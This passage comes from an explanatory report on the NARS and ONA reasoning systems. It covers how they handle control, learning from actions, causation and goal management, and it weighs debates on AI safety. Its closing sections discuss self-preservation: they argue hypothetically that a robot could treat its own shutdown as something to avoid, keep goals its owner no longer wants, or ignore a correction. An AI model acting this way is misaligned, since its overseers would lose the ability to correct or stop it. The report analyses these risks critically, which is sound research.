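It is also his answer to the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. In *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, he has the system work with whatever knowledge it happens to recall, for as long as its resources allow, rather than looking for a faster algorithm for each type of problem. This keeps a hard problem from paralysing the system, which is an advantage for a robot with other tasks. But it doesn't reduce the number of possibilities, and a system that looks at only a few of them can easily miss the one that matters.

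### Is it still an algorithm?

Wang argues against treating a record of the steps NARS took on a particular question as an algorithm, because the record exists only after the work is done and can't be used to predict how the system will handle the question next time. Calling it an algorithm would make the word useless for analysing the system.

He accepts the objection at two other scales. A single working cycle follows an explicit algorithm, which turns the current memory into a slightly different one. The system's whole life is also a computation, with everything it receives as the input and everything it reports as the output. He denies only that NARS is computing at the scale in between, where somebody asks a question and waits for the answer.

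The question and the system's history together determine the answer, even with the random draws. Wang and colleagues prefer to run OpenNARS as a single thread so that the same initial memory and the same complete experience produce exactly the same behaviour. Otherwise, they would find it even harder to debug.

That is enough to support the practical point that nobody can look up in advance how NARS will solve a problem or how much time and memory it will need. It doesn't support Wang's stronger claim that systems like NARS invalidate arguments against AI that rest on human thought being non-algorithmic, including Roger Penrose's. Penrose argued that no computation could reproduce human mathematical insight, and on Wang's account the whole life of NARS is a computation. If Penrose's argument worked, it would apply to NARS too, so it needs a different reply.

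### ONA and its queue of events

In *OpenNARS for Applications*, Hammer and Lofthouse replaced much of this machinery. OpenNARS had been used both to test new ideas and to build working applications, including one that identified jaywalkers in street-camera video. Some of the ideas were unfinished, but the applications needed reliable parts. Years of gradual changes had also made the code hard to maintain. Their new system, ONA, is a separate implementation in C.

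ONA starts each cycle with an event, a statement that carries a time, rather than with a concept. It keeps events in a fixed-size queue and takes those with the highest priority instead of drawing at random. It uses the event's term to find its concept directly. ONA then picks other high-priority concepts that share a term with the event or are linked to it in time, and adjusts a threshold to keep their number close to a set target. It combines the event with a belief from each of these concepts, adds the conclusions to the queue, and returns the event with a lower priority.

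New input enters with a priority of 1. For a conclusion, ONA multiplies four numbers: the priority of the event that led to it, the priority of the concept that supplied the belief, the expectation of the conclusion, and 1 / log2(1 + n), where n is the conclusion's complexity. If the belief is a prediction, its expectation replaces the concept's priority. Priority therefore falls quickly along long, doubtful chains of reasoning. For example, the statement robin → animal has a complexity of 3, one for each term and one for the arrow. If the event has priority 1, the concept has priority 0.5 and the conclusion has an expectation of 0.9, the new event gets 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. With the same values, a conclusion with a complexity of 7 would get 0.15.

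When its concept memory is full, ONA deletes the least useful concept rather than the one with the lowest priority. It calculates usefulness by dividing the number of times it has used the concept by one plus the time since the last use. A concept used fifty times, most recently 99 steps ago, scores 50/100, or 0.5. A new concept that ONA has just used for the first time scores 1, so ONA would delete the older concept first.

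A strict queue brings back the risk of starvation. ONA lowers an event's priority both when it uses the event and while the event waits, so new input quickly reaches the front and an old event may be dropped before ONA processes it again. This suits a robot that has to respond to what is in front of it, but ONA is unlikely to return to a hard question from yesterday unless somebody asks it again.

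ONA also uses one process for inference about time and action, and another for inference about what things are and how they relate. Hammer and Lofthouse found this simpler than OpenNARS's uniform treatment. The two processes still share a memory and a logic, but the split complicates the claim that a single process does everything.

Hammer and Lofthouse report that ONA performed much better than OpenNARS. In one test, the system has to undo a screw without a screwdriver, and the solution is to melt a toothbrush and reshape it. ONA found this consistently within 30 inference steps, while OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. The researchers also ran each system for 24 hours on the video game Pong. OpenNARS hit the ball 2.5 times for every miss (about 71% of the time), and ONA hit it 156.6 times for every miss (about 99%). ONA's Pong test was also harder, with three actions instead of two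 and a ball that moved about twice as fast.

Both programs use Non-Axiomatic Logic, and both had the knowledge they needed to solve the toothbrush problem, so most of the gap, which is more than three thousand to one, probably comes from the choice of inferences. These results don't isolate the effect of the queue, because the programs differ in many ways besides how they choose events. A later version of OpenNARS might narrow the gap, since the comparison predates the 3.1.0 design.

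### Tuning, scaling and recent work on control

Control is the least settled part of NARS. In 2020, Wang and colleagues described the language and logic as relatively stable and the control mechanism as "still under study and development". In his course notes, Wang also calls control less mature than the logic. Implementers continue to change it. For example, *NARS implementation in MeTTA* (Isaev, 2024) combines ideas from several earlier versions with a new structure.

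No proof shows that any of these designs makes the best use of its resources. Wang and colleagues argue that no strategy could be optimal when future situations are unknown "even in a statistical sense", though some are more reasonable than others. Their overall aim is to raise the total achievement of all tasks, with more weight on those of higher priority. Using this aim to compare designs fairly would require weights set from outside the system, because the system sets many of the priorities itself, and a design that gave low priority to everything it was bad at would score well.

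The design also has many parameters, including the size of each bag, the speed of forgetting and the default budgets of new tasks. Wang and colleagues say that together these decide a system's "personality". Small differences can have large effects. Suppose two copies of NARS differ only in the default durability of their tasks, 0.90 in the first and 0.99 in the second. After fifty periods of decay from a priority of 1, a task in the first copy has fallen to 0.005, or to the floor set by its quality, while a task in the second is still at 0.61.

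How much tuning NARS needs in practice is less clear. Hammer and Lofthouse ran all their varied examples on ONA with the same default settings. But Christian Hahm, a doctoral student at Temple, proposed using evolutionary algorithms to spare designers from "manually tweaking" parameters for each domain and experiment. These algorithms test many variants of a system, then copy and alter the best ones. According to the programme of Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025), some of his versions of NARS evolved to control robots better on certain tasks. In *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (2025), Hahm also tested NARS as the mind of simulated animals, but with its learning switched off, so that work can't show how well the control mechanism works as experience accumulates.

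At the same workshop, Wang presented a different approach, in which NARS can choose to carry out some steps of its own working cycle as operations. The 2020 design included one called "remind", which deliberately activates a concept. A robot could in principle learn that thinking about the garden tends to help when the water pressure drops, and then do so on purpose. To learn the effects of such operations, the system may first have to try them at random, which takes time and carries some risk. It would also still need its automatic mechanism to work reasonably well.

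There is much less evidence on scaling. Wang argues that NARS should cope with a huge memory because it never relied on searching a small one exhaustively. He expects its performance to decline gradually as problems get harder, but gives no measurements. The constant time per step supports part of his argument, since the system will keep running at the same pace as memory grows. But the useful beliefs may make up a smaller share of what it could select, so it would need more steps to find them. To measure this, someone could put the same questions to a system with a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million beliefs, and count the correct answers after a fixed number of steps.

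The benchmark in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) comes close to this kind of test. It pairs reasoning problems with Narsese programs that are run in ONA, and it includes a problem only if ONA's answer matched the expected one. This is a sensible check that the programs are correct, but it removes the cases that matter most here, those in which ONA selected the wrong inferences or ran out of time.

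## How NARS learns what its actions do

Most beliefs in the examples so far came from sentences somebody typed. A system that acts also needs beliefs about what its actions lead to, and nobody can supply these in advance for every lever and switch. NARS learns them with the seventh and eighth layers of its logic, which add time and operations. The core of the method is the induction rule NARS used to conclude from one yellow robin that robins are yellow.

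### Events and their times

An event in NARS is a statement whose truth value depends on time, such as "the light is on". *Goal and Operation*, a set of Wang's lecture notes from Temple University, describes three ways to represent time. The language has built-in relations for one event coming before another and for two events happening together. The system also uses its working cycle as an internal clock and stamps each event with the time it occurred. It can learn other concepts of time, such as "bedtime", from experience. NARS uses tense only when it communicates, because the "now" in a stored belief like "the light is on now" would soon refer to a different moment.

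A judgment about one moment can also serve as evidence for a timeless statement. If the hall light was on when the robot passed, that is weak evidence that the hall light is generally on.

An operation is an event that the system can cause itself, usually through a body or a tool. NARS does not try to list every condition and consequence of an operation. Wang argues that it therefore avoids the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged. A classical planner needs some way to represent that moving a cup doesn't change the color of the walls, whereas NARS has no belief about cups and walls unless it has learned one from experience. Its predictions may therefore miss side effects it has never encountered.

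### From a sequence to a rule

Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how ONA turns a sequence of events into a rule. The program keeps the latest events in a window of fixed length. When the window contains a situation A, an operation op and an outcome B, in that order, ONA induces the rule

(A, op) ⇒ B

This means that B will happen if the system carries out op right after A. The arrow is =/> in Narsese, and *DriftScript* lists it separately from the timeless "if–then". Cases in which B follows count as positive evidence and cases in which it doesn't count as negative. Revision pools this evidence as it does for any other belief.

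The longer the gap between two events, the less evidence they provide. ONA multiplies the confidence of one of them by β^|Δt|, where Δt is the gap and β is a constant below 1. If β is 0.8 and both events have a confidence of 0.9, an outcome one step later provides 0.65 units of evidence, and one ten steps later provides 0.09. This assigns credit only roughly. If a robot presses a lever, turns round and then finds food, turning round gets more credit than pressing the lever, even if the lever released the food, and only further trials can correct the mistake.

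The rule also stores the length of the gap. Revision averages the gaps from different trials, weighted by confidence, so the system learns roughly when to expect the outcome.

An outcome provides no evidence for the rule if it arrives after the situation has left the window. For example, a robot that overwaters a plant on Monday can't use this method to connect the overwatering with the yellow leaves on Friday. Newer versions of ONA replace the window with a component for temporal inference, which can also use events that the system has derived.

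### A light, a lever and some food

At first the system has no rules about its actions, so it has no basis for choosing which action to take. ONA therefore sometimes carries out random operations, which its developers call motor babbling.

Once a rule exists, ONA also uses it to predict outcomes and must detect when those predictions fail. Because it is hard to know how long to wait for an outcome, ONA sets no deadline. It adds a little negative evidence as soon as it makes a prediction, as though the prediction had already failed. If the outcome arrives, the positive evidence outweighs the negative.

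When ONA has a goal, it looks for rules in which an operation leads to that goal from a situation that has just occurred. For each rule, it applies the deduction function twice to combine the rule's truth value with the strength of the goal and the observation of the situation. The expectation of the result measures how strongly ONA should favour the operation. ONA carries out the operation with the highest expectation if that expectation exceeds a threshold.

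Suppose the goal is food, which arrives two steps after the system presses a lever, but only when a light is on. The goal and all observations have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, β is 0.8, and the threshold is 0.65. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat the light and the press as one event. Each success then provides 0.52 units of positive evidence. We also assume that each prediction adds 0.05 units of negative evidence in advance. In every trial below, the light has just come on.

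| Trial | What the system does | Food | Frequency of the rule | Confidence | Expectation for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presses at random | Yes | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Turns away at random | No | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Presses at random | Yes | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Presses by choice | Yes | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Presses by choice | No, the dispenser is empty | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

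One success leaves the expectation just below the threshold. The second trial provides no evidence about pressing, because the system did something else. After the third, the system can choose to press. If the dispenser stayed empty for two more presses after trial 5, the expectation would fall to 0.64 and the system would stop choosing the lever.

The frequency drops in trials 3 and 4 even though the lever worked, because the negative evidence that ONA added in advance stays in the total. With these numbers, the frequency for a lever that never failed would settle at about 0.91. Adding less evidence in advance would raise this limit, but the system would take longer to learn that a lever had broken. It learns this much faster from an explicit report. If a sensor had reported "no food" in trial 5 with a confidence of 0.9, the expectation would have fallen to 0.55 at once.

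If no operation passes the threshold, ONA turns the situations in its rules into goals. For example, if the light is off, the system may adopt the goal of having it on, and flip a switch if it has a rule about switches. Hammer and Lofthouse tested a chain of this kind with three switches and two operations, "goto" and "activate". After observing a user activate two of the switches, the system went to the third and activated it on its own, using rules in which variables had replaced the particular switches.

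The system stops trying an operation at random in a given situation once it has a sufficiently confident rule about what the operation does there. Running for a long time doesn't by itself end these trials, so a robot that moves to a new house after five years can start experimenting again. However, the system may settle for the first method that works. If the lever is slow and a nearby button is fast, a robot that already gets its food from the lever has less reason to try the button.

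### Causes and coincidences

One event can regularly follow another without being its effect. As Principia Cybernetica Web points out, the two may have a common cause, or the sequence may be a coincidence. NARS has no built-in causal relation that would distinguish these cases from causation. Wang's lecture notes describe causation as a notion that the system acquires and that varies between domains.

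Bowen Xu and Wang develop this view in *Causal Inference in NARS*, listed in the AGI Conference's *Accepted papers* (2024). They treat prediction as the primary meaning of causation and argue that different contexts add further requirements. For example, a doctor who asks what caused a death wants to know what to treat, while a judge wants to know whom to hold responsible. They give working examples for both sensorimotor events and abstract reasoning.

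With this approach, NARS separates causes from coincidences mainly by counting. If the doorbell happens to ring two steps before food arrives, ONA may form the rule that the doorbell predicts food. If the coincidence doesn't recur, each ring without food lowers the rule's frequency, which, with the numbers used above, falls below one half after eleven more rings.

A hidden common cause is harder to detect because the sequence does recur. Suppose a cat's owner comes home every evening, turns on the hall light and then puts out food. A robot that can't see the owner correctly learns that the light predicts food. But if it is asked to get the cat fed, it may adopt the light as a subgoal and flip the switch itself, and no food will appear. After twenty evenings with the owner and twenty failures of its own, all counted equally, the rule has a frequency of 0.5. That value is wrong in both cases,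 since food always follows when the owner turns on the light and never when the robot does.

The robot can recover if its experience contains something that distinguishes the two cases. ONA can learn longer sequences, so it could form one rule for a light that follows the sound of the front door and another for a light that follows its own flip of the switch. If the robot can't hear the door, it can still notice its own action. But ONA has no step that looks for a missing cause, and it finds these rules only if they arise from the events in its window and stay in memory.

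Trying actions at random helps ONA learn their effects because a random action has no common cause with its outcome. In this respect, the trials are a little like a randomised experiment. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues argue in *Intervening in Time* that people can't separate what they learn by intervening from what they learn by watching how events unfold in time. ONA's random trials combine the two in a similar way.

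But an experiment also needs a comparison, and the rule (A, op) ⇒ B doesn't contain one. Suppose the dispenser releases food whenever the light comes on, whatever the robot does. Every press is followed by food, so the evidence for "light, press, food" is entirely positive, and the robot keeps pressing a lever that does nothing. It may also have a rule that the light alone predicts food, with just as much evidence. Comparing the two rules would show that pressing makes no difference, but the decision procedure Hammer describes doesn't compare them. In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported similar habits in pigeons that he fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

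### Johansson's three experiments

Robert Johansson, a psychologist at Stockholm University, tested this kind of learning with tasks from animal research on operant conditioning, in which behaviour changes because of its consequences. In *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024), he used a version of ONA with semantic inference switched off, so it could learn only from events and actions. It had two operations, "left" and "right", and initially a 90% chance of acting at random.

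In each trial, ONA received a few sentences describing which symbols were in which positions, followed by the goal G. In training, it was then told that G had happened if its choice was correct, or that G had not happened if it was wrong. Johansson arranged the trials in blocks of twelve and gave no feedback in the baseline and test blocks.

| Task | Correct choice | Training before the test | Result in training | Test score |
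|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple discrimination | The side where A1 is | 3 blocks (36 trials) | 100% by the second block | 100% over 36 trials |
| Changed contingencies, before the reversal | The side where A1 is | 4 blocks (48 trials) | 100% after two blocks | 100% over 24 trials |
| Changed contingencies, after the reversal | The side where A2 is | 4 blocks (48 trials) | 75% in the last block | 91.7% over 24 trials |
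| Conditional discrimination | B1 if the sample is A1, B2 if it is A2 | 6 blocks (72 trials) | More than 75% after two blocks | 100% over 36 trials |

ONA learned the reversed task more slowly than the original one. It needed 24 trials to reach a perfect score on the original task, but after 48 trials of retraining it still got three of the last twelve wrong. Its test score of 22 out of 24 was better, though there were too few trials to make much of the difference.

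Johansson's truth values show why relearning takes time. In his example, the rule for choosing the left when A1 is there has frequency 0.98 and confidence 0.41. One failure provides evidence with frequency 0 and confidence 0.19. Revision combines the two into frequency 0.74 and confidence 0.48, so the rule's expectation falls from 0.70 to 0.62. Two more failures would bring it just below one half. The system would then return to random actions, discover that the other side works, and form a new rule.

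A longer history makes this slower. By the end of the simple task, the average confidence of the two correct rules was 0.82. A rule with that confidence and a frequency of 0.98 would need nineteen failures of the same size before its frequency fell below one half, and each arrangement of the symbols came up only 24 times in retraining. If this explanation is right, doubling the original training should delay relearning considerably, which would be easy to test. A robot's most practised habits would also be the hardest to change, which is reasonable if a failure is probably a fluke but a problem if the robot's surroundings have changed for good.

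The conditional task is the most interesting of the three because ONA has to find out which details matter. After one rewarded choice, it forms several rules. In Johansson's example, the sample is A1, B1 is on the right, and ONA chooses the right. The full rule, which includes the sample and the position of B1, starts with a confidence of only 0.15. A simpler rule that ignores the sample starts at 0.21, so ONA acts on it first. This soon leads to errors, since B1 is the wrong choice whenever the sample is A2. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the simpler rule's frequency approaches 0.5, and so does its expectation, however high its confidence becomes. The full rules keep succeeding, and their average confidence rose from 0.13 to 0.70 during training.

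These experiments show that ONA can form rules from a few examples, correct them and replace them, with the same settings in every task. But the tasks are very small. In simple discrimination, only eight possible rules connect one symbol in one position with one action, and four of them always work. A program that recorded which action had been correct in each of the two arrangements would also get a perfect score. Johansson also gave ONA the symbols and positions ready-made, supplied the goal, and provided feedback immediately after each choice. He reports no repeated runs. In the second task, ONA's baseline scores were below 25%, though he had expected 50% by chance. The scores may have been this low because trials in which ONA did nothing counted as wrong.

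Johansson concludes that the results position NARS as a "robust model for AGI". That claim is much too strong for experiments with two actions and a handful of symbols, although he does recommend harder tests, including robotics. One informative test would add fifty irrelevant objects to every scene. With two relevant objects among them, there would be 1,326 pairs that might matter. Hammer explains that ONA keeps only a limited number of rules for each outcome and drops those with the lowest expectation. In the conditional task, the correct rule started out weaker than simpler competing rules, so in a crowded scene ONA might delete it before enough evidence for it accumulated.

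### Relations without direct training

People can also respond correctly to relations that nobody has taught them directly. Someone who hears that espresso is stronger than an americano, and an americano stronger than a café au lait, can work out that the café au lait is weaker than the espresso. If they then taste the americano and find it bitter, they may expect the espresso to be more bitter. *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (Johansson, 2025) takes this example from relational frame theory, which holds that this ability underlies human language and reasoning. The relations are "arbitrarily applicable" because they depend on context and learning, not on what the things look like.

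Two earlier projects by Johansson and colleagues moved towards this with extended versions of NARS. In the first, the system learned to match a sample with an object of the same colour. It formed a rule about blue and a general rule with a variable in place of the colour from one rewarded match between two blue objects. It could then match colours that were not in its training. In the second, two symbols led to the same rewarded action, and the system came to treat them as equivalent.

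In the 2025 paper, Johansson extends this in theory with a mechanism called acquired relations. When the system learns that choosing blue on the left works if the sample is red, it would also derive a statement relating red to blue, and another relating the two positions. It could then reason about these relations apart from the action that produced them. To avoid generating too many new statements, the system would derive these relations only when it actually carries out an operation.

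Johansson works through two tasks. In the first, the system learns that some symbols in a group go together, and learns to clap when it sees B1. The logic then allows it to derive that it should also clap for C1, which is in the same group but has never been paired with clapping. The second task adds cues for "same" and "opposite". The system learns to clap for B1 and wave for B2, and its derived response to a symbol changes with the cue.

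Johansson had not implemented acquired relations in ONA or run either task, and he leaves empirical validation to future work. But the paper in places describes its derivations as "experiments" in which NARS "successfully derived" relations. These relations are untrained only in a limited sense, because both tasks begin with pretraining in which the system learns, with other symbols, that a relation works in reverse and that two relations can combine into a third. The system then has to transfer these patterns to new symbols. The pretraining is consistent with relational frame theory, in which people learn such patterns from many examples.

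The derivations show that the extended logic can reach the right answers if someone chooses the right steps. A running system would have to choose those steps itself while also spending time on its other beliefs and unfinished tasks. Johansson also simplified the choice by offering two options at a time, whereas studies with people typically offer more.

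## How goals arise, conflict and change

In the light and lever example, someone gave the system its goal. A running NARS gets some goals this way and derives many more from the goals and beliefs it already has. The derived goals compete with the original ones and sometimes outlast them. Wang sees this as a source of much that is admirable in human motivation and as one reason no designer can guarantee that an AI will be safe.

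### Desire-values and subgoals

A goal is an event that the system tries to bring about. NARS gives the event a desire-value, which has a frequency and a confidence, just as a truth-value does. Formally, the desire-value of an event G is the truth-value of the statement

G ⇒ D

where D stands for the system's overall desired state. D exists only to define desire, and the system has no such statement in memory.

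This definition lets NARS reason about goals with rules it already has. If A leads to C and C is a goal, A becomes a goal. Suppose an owner asks a household robot to keep the tomato plants alive. The robot believes that watering keeps them alive and that a full rain barrel makes watering possible, so it derives the goal of watering and then the goal of a full barrel. If the original goal and both beliefs have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the deduction function gives the watering goal a confidence of 0.81 and the barrel goal 0.73. Wang's textbook doesn't specify a function for each goal rule, and the programmers of existing versions may not have justified their choices well, so Xu argues for using this one.

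NARS doesn't act on a derived goal immediately because, as *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains, an action that serves one goal might ruin a more important one. Revision first combines the new evidence with the system's existing evidence for and against the goal. The system then pursues the goal only if the resulting expectation exceeds a threshold, and it looks for subgoals if it can't achieve the goal directly.

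Suppose the robot also wants a clean floor. This goal gives vacuuming a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81, which is about 4.3 units of evidence in favour, and an expectation of about 0.9. The goal of not waking the sleeping baby adds 3 units of evidence against vacuuming. The expectation falls to 0.58, so with a threshold of 0.65 the robot doesn't vacuum. If vacuuming would also get the crumbs out of the sofa, and that goal adds another 4.3 units in favour, the expectation rises to 0.72 and the robot vacuums, waking the baby.

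Under this scheme, nothing is absolutely forbidden, and enough minor reasons can outweigh a goal that the owner considers far more important. Priority also affects the outcome, since a busy robot might start vacuuming before it has considered the baby.

### How a means becomes an end

Once NARS has derived a goal, it treats it as independent of its parent goal. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2022) states that the system keeps only a limited record of where a goal came from. The psychologist Gordon Allport described something similar in people in 1937 and called it functional autonomy. In NARS, this independence can lead to what Wang calls "goal alienation", in which a derived goal no longer serves its parent or even interferes with it.

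For example, suppose the robot later derives the goal of a full rain barrel from two more jobs, washing the car and topping up the pond, using separate beliefs of the same strength. Each job contributes 2.7 units of evidence. In autumn the owner pulls up the tomatoes, sells the car and fills in the pond.

| Situation | Evidence for a full barrel / total | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot needs water for the tomatoes | 2.7 / 2.7 | 0.86 |
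| It also needs water for the car and the pond | 8.1 / 8.1 | 0.94 |
| It no longer needs water for anything | 8.1 / 8.1 | 0.94 |
| The owner tells it, at confidence 0.9, to stop | 8.1 / 17.1 | 0.47 |

None of the owner's changes is evidence against a full barrel, so the expectation doesn't fall in autumn. Revision adds evidence and can't remove what a particular job contributed. If the owner says nothing and the desire stays in memory, the robot keeps filling the barrel. In January the water freezes and splits the barrel, so the robot has no water when the owner plants tomatoes again in spring.

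Wang accepts this risk because tracking where every goal came from would take too much time and memory, and because a derived goal is often worth keeping in case it serves other goals later. He also attributes music, games and the pleasure scientists take in their work to goal alienation, as people now pursue all of these for their own sake. Wang says a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would have no intelligence.

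As a compromise, a system could keep full records for a few important goals and forget the origins of the rest. Hahm and colleagues mention a simpler measure, entering the original goals again from time to time. This would keep the tomato goal on the robot's list but wouldn't remove the barrel goal.

### Xu's paradox of avoidance

The vacuuming example assumed that NARS can represent a wish to avoid something. In July 2026, Xu showed that the usual way of representing it can produce the opposite of what the designer intended. By convention, NARS researchers had written "avoid G" as a goal of bringing about not-G. Suppose a system wants to avoid getting hurt and has two beliefs, both with confidence 0.99:

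- Pressing a button while a light is on leads to hurt (frequency 0.7).
- Pressing the button, in general, is followed by no hurt (frequency 0.9).

The second belief makes pressing look like a means to "no hurt", so the system presses the button needlessly when the light is off. It may also press when the light is on, and get hurt while trying to avoid it, because the second belief has the higher frequency and supports pressing more strongly than the first opposes it.

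Xu traces the paradox to two meanings of the same notation. It can mean that not-G is desirable, (not G) ⇒ D, which is a reason to do anything that tends to be followed by not-G. It can also mean that G is undesirable, G ⇒ (not D), which is only a reason to avoid whatever leads to G. The logic couldn't express the second meaning because it had no definition of "not D".

Xu solves this by defining "not D" as the opposite of the desired state and adding a new kind of sentence, the anti-goal, for an event the system should avoid. An anti-goal G has an aversion-value, which is the truth-value of G ⇒ (not D). If A leads to C and C is an anti-goal, A becomes an anti-goal too. A system with hurt as an anti-goal now derives an anti-goal of pressing while the light is on, and has no reason to press when the light is off.

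Sometimes avoiding an event requires action, such as turning on a fan to prevent overheating. For these cases Xu adds an internal operation, "prevent", which turns an anti-goal of overheating into a goal of preventing it. To conclude that the fan prevents overheating, the system needs evidence that overheating follows when the fan is off but not when it is on, a comparison that the robot that kept pressing a useless lever never made.

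Xu tested the proposal on a minimal system with one button. In each run, the system tried pressing and not pressing at random for 80 cycles, then acted on what it had derived for another 80. It behaved as intended in all four cases:

| What pressing does when the light is on | Input | Derived | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings food | Goal: food | Goal: press | Presses |
| Causes hurt | Anti-goal: hurt | Anti-goal: press | Does not press |
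| Prevents hurt | Anti-goal: hurt | Goal: press | Presses |
| Prevents food | Goal: food | Anti-goal: press | Does not press |

Xu also cites a 2012 experiment by Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues. People found it easier to learn to act for a reward or hold back to avoid a punishment than to hold back for a reward or act to avoid a punishment. In Xu's logic, only the two harder tasks require the extra step of learning about prevention, but Guitart-Masip's team explained the difference by a very different mechanism.

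The test checks that the rules work as designed. Each case involves a single relation between pressing and its outcome, so none combines the two conflicting beliefs that caused the paradox. Xu wrote the rule for recognising prevention and attached it to the new operation with a confidence of 0.99, so the system didn't learn it. The change fixes only avoidance, so a system that wants food can still derive the goal of pressing a useless lever.

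### Self-monitoring and emotion-like signals

NARS refers to itself with a built-in term, SELF. At first, the term's meaning consists only of the operations the system can carry out, and it grows with experience. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) shows how SELF can lead to new goals. The system is told that Michael sold a car and then became rich, and from this one case it forms a general rule with a confidence of 0.31. Given the goal of becoming rich, it applies the rule to itself and derives the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.28. The goal's expectation is 0.64, so with a threshold of 0.65 the system would need a little more evidence before trying to sell one.

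Some internal operations act on the system's own reasoning. One produces a goal from a judgment, so that "it is cold" can lead to "close the window". Another lowers the system's confidence in a belief. This operation was part of the 2018 design but appears among the unresolved issues in the 2020 one.

NARS also computes several signals about its own state, which its designers describe in emotional terms. The main one is satisfaction, which measures how closely the system's beliefs about events match its desires, averaged over recent events. In the 2020 design, Wang and colleagues add alertness (how inadequate the system's knowledge is), busyness (how short of time it is) and well-being (how normally its body is working). They combine the four into a single "pleasure value", but don't let any of them override the system's other goals.

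These signals influence control. The system gives more processing to concepts it associates with very high or very low satisfaction, and in an emergency it needs less confidence before it acts. It is more likely to create new goals when satisfied, and concentrates on its existing goals when dissatisfied. Li's *Functionalist Emotion Model in Artificial General Intelligence* likewise treats emotion as a way to choose tasks and respond quickly under pressure.

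The 2020 formula for how fully the system has achieved a goal seems to be inverted. It takes the difference between the expectation of the desire and the expectation of the matching belief. Suppose the desire for a door to be open has an expectation of 0.95, and the belief that it is open has an expectation of 0.05. The formula gives 0.9, so the system would treat the goal as nearly achieved and cut its priority by 90%, even though it believes the door is shut. Subtracting the difference from 1 would fix this and match the 2018 description of satisfaction.

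An operation called "feel" turns a signal into an ordinary input sentence. In one example, the system runs away from a wolf, receives the input that it wasn't hurt, and gets a satisfaction reading of 0.65. It then derives the belief that running from a nearby wolf leads to satisfaction, with a frequency of 0.59 and a confidence of 0.40. In another example, it answers that it feels fear when a wolf is near, but only because the programmers entered beliefs that connect injury with fright and fright with fear.

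Neither example is evidence that the system feels anything. In the first, it reports a running average, and in the second, it draws a conclusion from typed sentences. Wang and colleagues believe the design enables NARS to be conscious, but they argue for this on philosophical grounds, and their examples don't test it.

### Education as a safety method

Wang (2012) concludes in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* that if goals drift in this way, giving an AI the right goals at the start won't be enough to make it safe. He adds that even a well-meaning system can do harm through ignorance. He therefore rejects a central assumption of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" programme, that an AI could keep its goals stable while repeatedly modifying itself. He thinks a system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so people should make it safe mainly by educating it.

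In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) expect the first general AI to start out like a baby, with little knowledge and few resources. Its developers could confine it, monitor it, reset it if necessary, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. They would teach it peaceful ways to achieve its goals and the value of relationships. The Future of Life Institute describes a related project by Bas Steunebrink, in which researchers would teach and test a growing AI in complex, unforeseen environments instead of relying on mathematical proof alone.

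In April 2012, Wang debated the issue in a published exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Muehlhauser wanted to speed up safety research and slow down work on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. Wang replied that nobody had enough evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, and that nobody could work out how to educate an AI without knowing how it worked. Muehlhauser answered that researchers could work on some safety problems, such as finding out what people really want, without a working AI.

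They disagreed most about final goals, the ones a system pursues for their own sake. Muehlhauser accepted that a system's other goals would change with experience, but he expected an advanced AI to protect its final goals. He relied on an argument from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If a robot's final goal is to keep tomatoes alive and somebody removes that goal, the tomatoes are less likely to survive. A robot that understands this has a reason to prevent the change, and a similar reason to prevent its own shutdown. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself give the robot better goals.

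Wang agrees that AI systems will very likely derive goals of protecting themselves and acquiring resources, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had called basic drives. But he points out that people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued above everything else, and that their other goals usually restrain these. He would let such goals form but try to stop them from becoming dominant.

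Bostrom's argument doesn't apply directly to NARS, which has no special class of final goals and can lose even its original ones. But NARS's ordinary rules could lead to a similar result. If the robot believes that the tomatoes will die after a shutdown, Xu's logic makes the shutdown an anti-goal. Every other job that requires a working robot adds support for this anti-goal, which may persist after the tomatoes are gone. Goal alienation, which Wang uses to argue against fixed goals, could therefore also preserve a drive for self-protection.

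The robot can also ignore a correction without having a goal of resisting it. When three jobs had supported the goal of filling the barrel, one instruction was enough to stop the robot. If seven jobs had supported that goal, the same instruction would have left its expectation at 0.67, just above the threshold, and the robot would have kept filling the barrel.

Wang's case for education assumes that good lessons last, which hasn't been tested. Lessons become beliefs and goals in NARS, so if experience can undo the designer's goals, it can undo those lessons too. The comparison with children supports his case only to a limited extent, because children are born with social instincts that NARS doesn't have.

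Bieger and colleagues also assume that a young AI will be harmless, that its developers will notice if it starts to improve itself rapidly, and that they will have time to intervene. They give reasons for these assumptions but no experimental evidence. *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* objects that harmless behaviour early on may be weak evidence of what a system will do once it becomes more powerful. The comparison to a baby also fits today's leading systems poorly, because a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before it is released.

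Muehlhauser's case instead assumes that a highly capable system will have final goals stable enough to be worth protecting. He defined intelligence as the efficient use of resources to satisfy a system's preferences, which takes the preferences as given. Wang replied that nobody would ever build such an AI, but neither of them had a system on which to test the question. If Wang is right that all goals drift, a capable AI may have less reason to defend any particular goal, but its designers will also know less about what it will later be trying to do.

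## Lifelong adaptation compared with reinforcement learning and neural networks

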